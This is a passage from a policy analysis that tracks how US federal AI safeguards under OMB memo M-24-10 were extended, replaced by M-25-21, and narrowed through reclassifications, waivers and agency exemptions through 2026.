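Other civil liberties groups welcomed the memo but criticised its exceptions. The ACLU praised the broad range of presumed uses but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement significantly undercut the protections. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Federal Government Announces New Rules on Artificial Intelligence; Brennan Center Reacts* (2024) objected to agencies' "expansive discretion" to waive or opt out of the safeguards. EPIC thought the guidance went further than most US regulation of AI, but wanted it to also cover systems that were not a principal basis for a decision.

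The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights responded more warmly. In *OMB Guidance Is Major Milestone in Advancing Equitable, Civil Rights Informed Future* (2024), its president, Maya Wiley, called the memo "one step further" towards a future that "begins to address" the harms of technology. She also credited it with putting the principles of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* into practice. The coalition had said the same of the draft in almost the same words.

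## What happened to the safeguards after March 2024

M-24-10's safeguards had little time to take effect. Agencies had to comply by 1 December 2024, but OMB extended the deadline by up to a year for most of the systems they had reported. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced the memo with M-25-21, which kept impact assessments, testing and the rules on waivers but dropped individual notice, general opt-outs and the duty to compare results between demographic groups. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the new requirements, and several of the largest had not published evidence of compliance by then.

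### The first deadline, December 2024

Agencies had to publish their first compliance plans in September 2024 and ask OMB for any extensions by 15 October, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required them to report waivers and determinations.

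The first results came out in mid-December. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 1,757 uses of AI at 37 agencies, which had classed 227 of them as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. According to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, 206 of those had received an extension of up to a year, so about nine in ten of the systems that needed safeguards did not have to have all the safeguards in place on time.

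That figure makes agencies look less prepared than they were, because they could request an extension for particular practices and meet the rest. *AI in Action*, from the federal Chief Information Officers Council, reported that agencies had finished impact assessments for over 80 percent of these uses and independent evaluations for over 70 percent. By 23 January 2025, OMB had raised the totals to 2,133 uses at 41 agencies, including 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses.

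Much less is known about waivers. It is unclear how many waivers and determinations agencies issued that year, or how many agencies published the summaries that M-24-10 required. An agency with an extra year to comply had little reason to seek a waiver.

Meanwhile the Leadership Conference had turned to the companies that sell AI to the government. On 29 April, it and seven other groups filed *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology’s Comments to OMB* (2024), which argued that vendors should also have to show that their systems are safe and do not discriminate. The groups wanted third-party audits, contract terms that give agencies access to data and models for testing, and penalties for vendors whose systems cause harm.

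OMB's director issued the procurement memo M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), on 24 September 2024. It told agencies to identify their contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI by 1 November and bring them into line with M-24-10 by 1 December. The Trump administration replaced this memo too, with M-25-22 in April 2025, as MeriTalk reported. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, later wrote AI-specific contract rules that were due to take effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the rules include changes industry groups had requested.

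### The March 2025 letter and the new memo

President Trump's first action on AI after returning to office in January 2025 was to revoke Executive Order 14110, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) recounts. That did not by itself cancel M-24-10, but on 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed OMB to revise the memo to fit a policy of strengthening American dominance in AI, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

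Thirteen organisations sent a letter on 6 March 2025 asking OMB's new director, Russell Vought, to keep two parts of M-24-10: the minimum practices, and the inventories with related transparency rules, such as notice to people harmed by an AI-assisted decision (ACLU 2025). The signatories included the Leadership Conference, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Urban League, which had all signed the coalition's 2023 comments. The ACLU also signed the letter, though it had not signed those comments.

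They chose arguments that might appeal to a Republican White House. They pointed out that Trump's own 2020 executive order had created the inventories and told agencies to look for uses of AI whose benefits significantly outweigh the risks. They also argued that AI that harms people wastes taxpayers' money.

The groups also argued that federal law required both parts. They were plainly right about the inventories, because the Advancing American AI Act requires every agency to keep one. Their argument is less convincing for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act required OMB to identify best practices for reducing discriminatory impact, but a list of best practices would satisfy that wording without forcing any agency to switch off a system.

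On 3 April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which "rescinds and replaces" M-24-10 and tells agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach". In the White House announcement (2025), Lynne Parker of the White House science and technology office said the new policies would "remove unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions" and make agencies more efficient. Greg Barbaccia, from OMB's technology office, blamed bureaucracy and outdated purchasing rules for a widening gap in government adoption of AI. The White House also promised "strong protections" for privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

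A White House fact sheet recast Chief AI Officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk. Promoting AI had always been part of the job, but the new description emphasized it more.

### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

Much of the structure survived, including Chief AI Officers, governance boards and inventories, and Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed that continuity. On the points that mattered most to the coalition, the two memos compare as follows:

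| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | A single category, high-impact AI |
| Presumed uses | AI that controls or significantly influences a listed decision | AI that serves as a principal basis for a listed decision |
| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities and mitigate harmful ones; stop if a risk of unlawful discrimination remains | Assess effects on civil rights; plan how to mitigate harms such as unlawful discrimination; monitor where feasible |
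| Waivers | Two grounds, yearly certification, public summary | The same |
| Determinations | Chief AI Officer decides; public summary | Another official may decide and notify the Chief AI Officer; public summary |
| Consultation | Consult affected groups | Offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate |
| Individual notice | Required for adverse decisions | Not required |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable | When appropriate |
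| Opt-out | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |

M-24-10 defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision. But it presumed that a listed use met this definition if the AI significantly influenced the outcome, so an agency that disagreed had to make a formal determination. In M-25-21, OMB wrote the "principal basis" test into the presumption itself, so an agency can now argue that a model that only advises a caseworker is not on the list. But OMB added that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, which should stop agencies from treating any human involvement as an exemption.

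The list still covers crime forecasting, facial recognition by police, immigration risk assessments, eligibility for benefits and the hiring of federal staff. FedScoop noted that it no longer mentions election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. OMB also left out detecting emotions, monitoring children at school and making recommendations about child custody, all of which the March letter had cited from M-24-10. The omitted uses can still meet the general definition, but agencies no longer have to presume that they do.

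M-25-21 does not mention equity or underserved communities in its safeguards. The benefits agency in the earlier example would still have to describe any data on protected groups, assess its fraud model's likely effect on civil rights, and watch for violations of the law. But it would not have to compare how often the model wrongly flags different groups. Without that comparison, the agency might never notice a disparity that would lead it to suspect unlawful discrimination.

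M-25-21 retains the right to appeal, but the loss of individual notice also weakens that right. Someone whose benefits stop can still ask for a human review, but they have little reason to challenge the model if they don't know it flagged their claim.

M-25-21 left the waiver rules almost unchanged. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, considers the "unacceptable impediment" ground more permissive than the Biden administration's standard, but M-24-10 and the draft before it used the same words. M-25-21 also kept the ban on delegating waivers. It loosened the rule on determinations by letting a less senior official take a system out of the high-impact category, although the Chief AI Officer may reverse that decision.

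M-25-21 also exempts a pilot programme from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. Agencies must still apply the practices to pilots where practicable. The exemption could matter a good deal, because Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known status in 2025 were at or before the pilot stage.

Some civil society groups were relieved that the administration had kept many of the risk management practices. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw this as a sign of broad support for guardrails, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

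### The 2025 inventories

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) told agencies to publish their next inventories by 28 January 2026, a deadline OMB had postponed because of a 43-day government shutdown. The inventories listed 3,611 uses in total, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive reported a 105 percent increase from the December 2024 count, while Brookings reported a 69 percent increase from the fuller 2024 count of January 2025.

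Part of the growth came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 reported AI uses to 425. It told FedScoop that this was mainly because it began to include research and development (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, up from 351 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses a year earlier. Their share of the inventory, however, fell from 16.5 to 12.3 percent. NASA, which has only one high-impact use, accounts for part of the drop, but the share would still have fallen to about 14 percent without it.

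To look for reclassification, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of those that had been rights-impacting or safety-impacting, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the downgrades included software that sorts threats for FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had been in neither category became high-impact. The new memo therefore did not remove large numbers of systems from the safeguards, at least among those that Brookings could trace.

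Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Many again relied on the "principal basis" test. Sorelle Friedler, who had worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that the test makes little technical sense, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. It is much easier to establish whether AI plays any part in the process, which was close to the test in the 2023 draft.

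Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the inventory entries for high-impact systems in full use lacked some of the required information about safeguards. These gaps leave the public unable to tell whether the safeguards were in place. An empty field does not prove that a safeguard was missing, and agencies had first published these inventories more than two months before the compliance deadline.

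### The deadline of 3 April 2026

From that date, agencies had to apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and the answers varied widely.

The deadline had some effect. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which has more high-impact systems than any other agency, filled in the safeguard fields for 90 of them. It retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage, where the requirements did not apply.

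NASA said its one high-impact system had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information on appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. The Environmental Protection Agency's only high-impact system in use did not yet meet all the requirements. The Energy Department had two high-impact systems in use, both built on Microsoft's Copilot, and reclassified them as not high-impact.

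The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had neither published updated inventories nor answered FedScoop's questions. Justice and Homeland Security have the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs. Those uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration and other officers use to photograph people and identify them by facial matching. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, though agencies had known the deadline for a year.

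Agencies also had to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April. Most of their inventories did not mention any. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department had waived the independent review of a tool that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool should not have needed a waiver. According to the entry FedScoop quoted, the Chief AI Officer had granted the waiver and informed OMB. The entry did not include a reason.

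Agencies seem to have used very few of the waivers that had worried the coalition. It was easier to decide that a system was not high-impact in the first place. M-25-21 requires a public summary of each such determination, but OMB's reporting guidance set a procedure and a date only for waivers, and readers have to look for determinations among thousands of inventory entries.

Agencies' own waiver procedures also differ. Langevin compared several compliance plans that agencies published in 2025. The GSA sends waiver requests to both its Chief AI Officer and a board of senior leaders, which comes close to the second opinion the coalition wanted. The Labor Department did not expect to grant waivers and had no separate process for them.

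The agencies reported all of these figures themselves. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that reported uses had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110. Such counts show how much there is to supervise, but they cannot show whether an agency's impact assessments were any good or whether its tests caught real problems.

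### New exemptions in 2026

The "principal basis" test soon exempted more systems. On 27 August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised departments that several common uses of AI in hiring, including evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). M-25-21, however, lists "pre-employment screening" for federal jobs among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

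OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, that review is what justifies the decision. It considered some agencies "overly cautious" and wanted to reassure them. Anex-Ries welcomed the clear instructions but objected that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates will probably influence who gets the job, even though none of the minimum practices would apply to it.

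OPM's argument is reasonable if the official reads every application closely and so makes the decision. But an official with 400 applications and an AI-generated ranking may read only the top 20, in which case the AI has in effect rejected the rest. Staff shortages make this more likely. In October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

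The Department of Homeland Security went further on waivers. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reported that the department's revised AI directive, in force since September 2026, lets its Chief AI Officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses. One of those bans covers improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. The department also removed or edited passages on equity and underserved communities.

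Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer could lift a ban without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". In 2023 the coalition had asked OMB for checks very similar to those Bowman said were missing.

The directive does require waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so when the officer waives one of M-25-21's minimum practices, he or she must still follow that memo and publish a summary of the waiver. But M-25-21 does not prohibit any particular use of AI. The bans are the department's own, and the memo's publication rule does not cover waivers of them.
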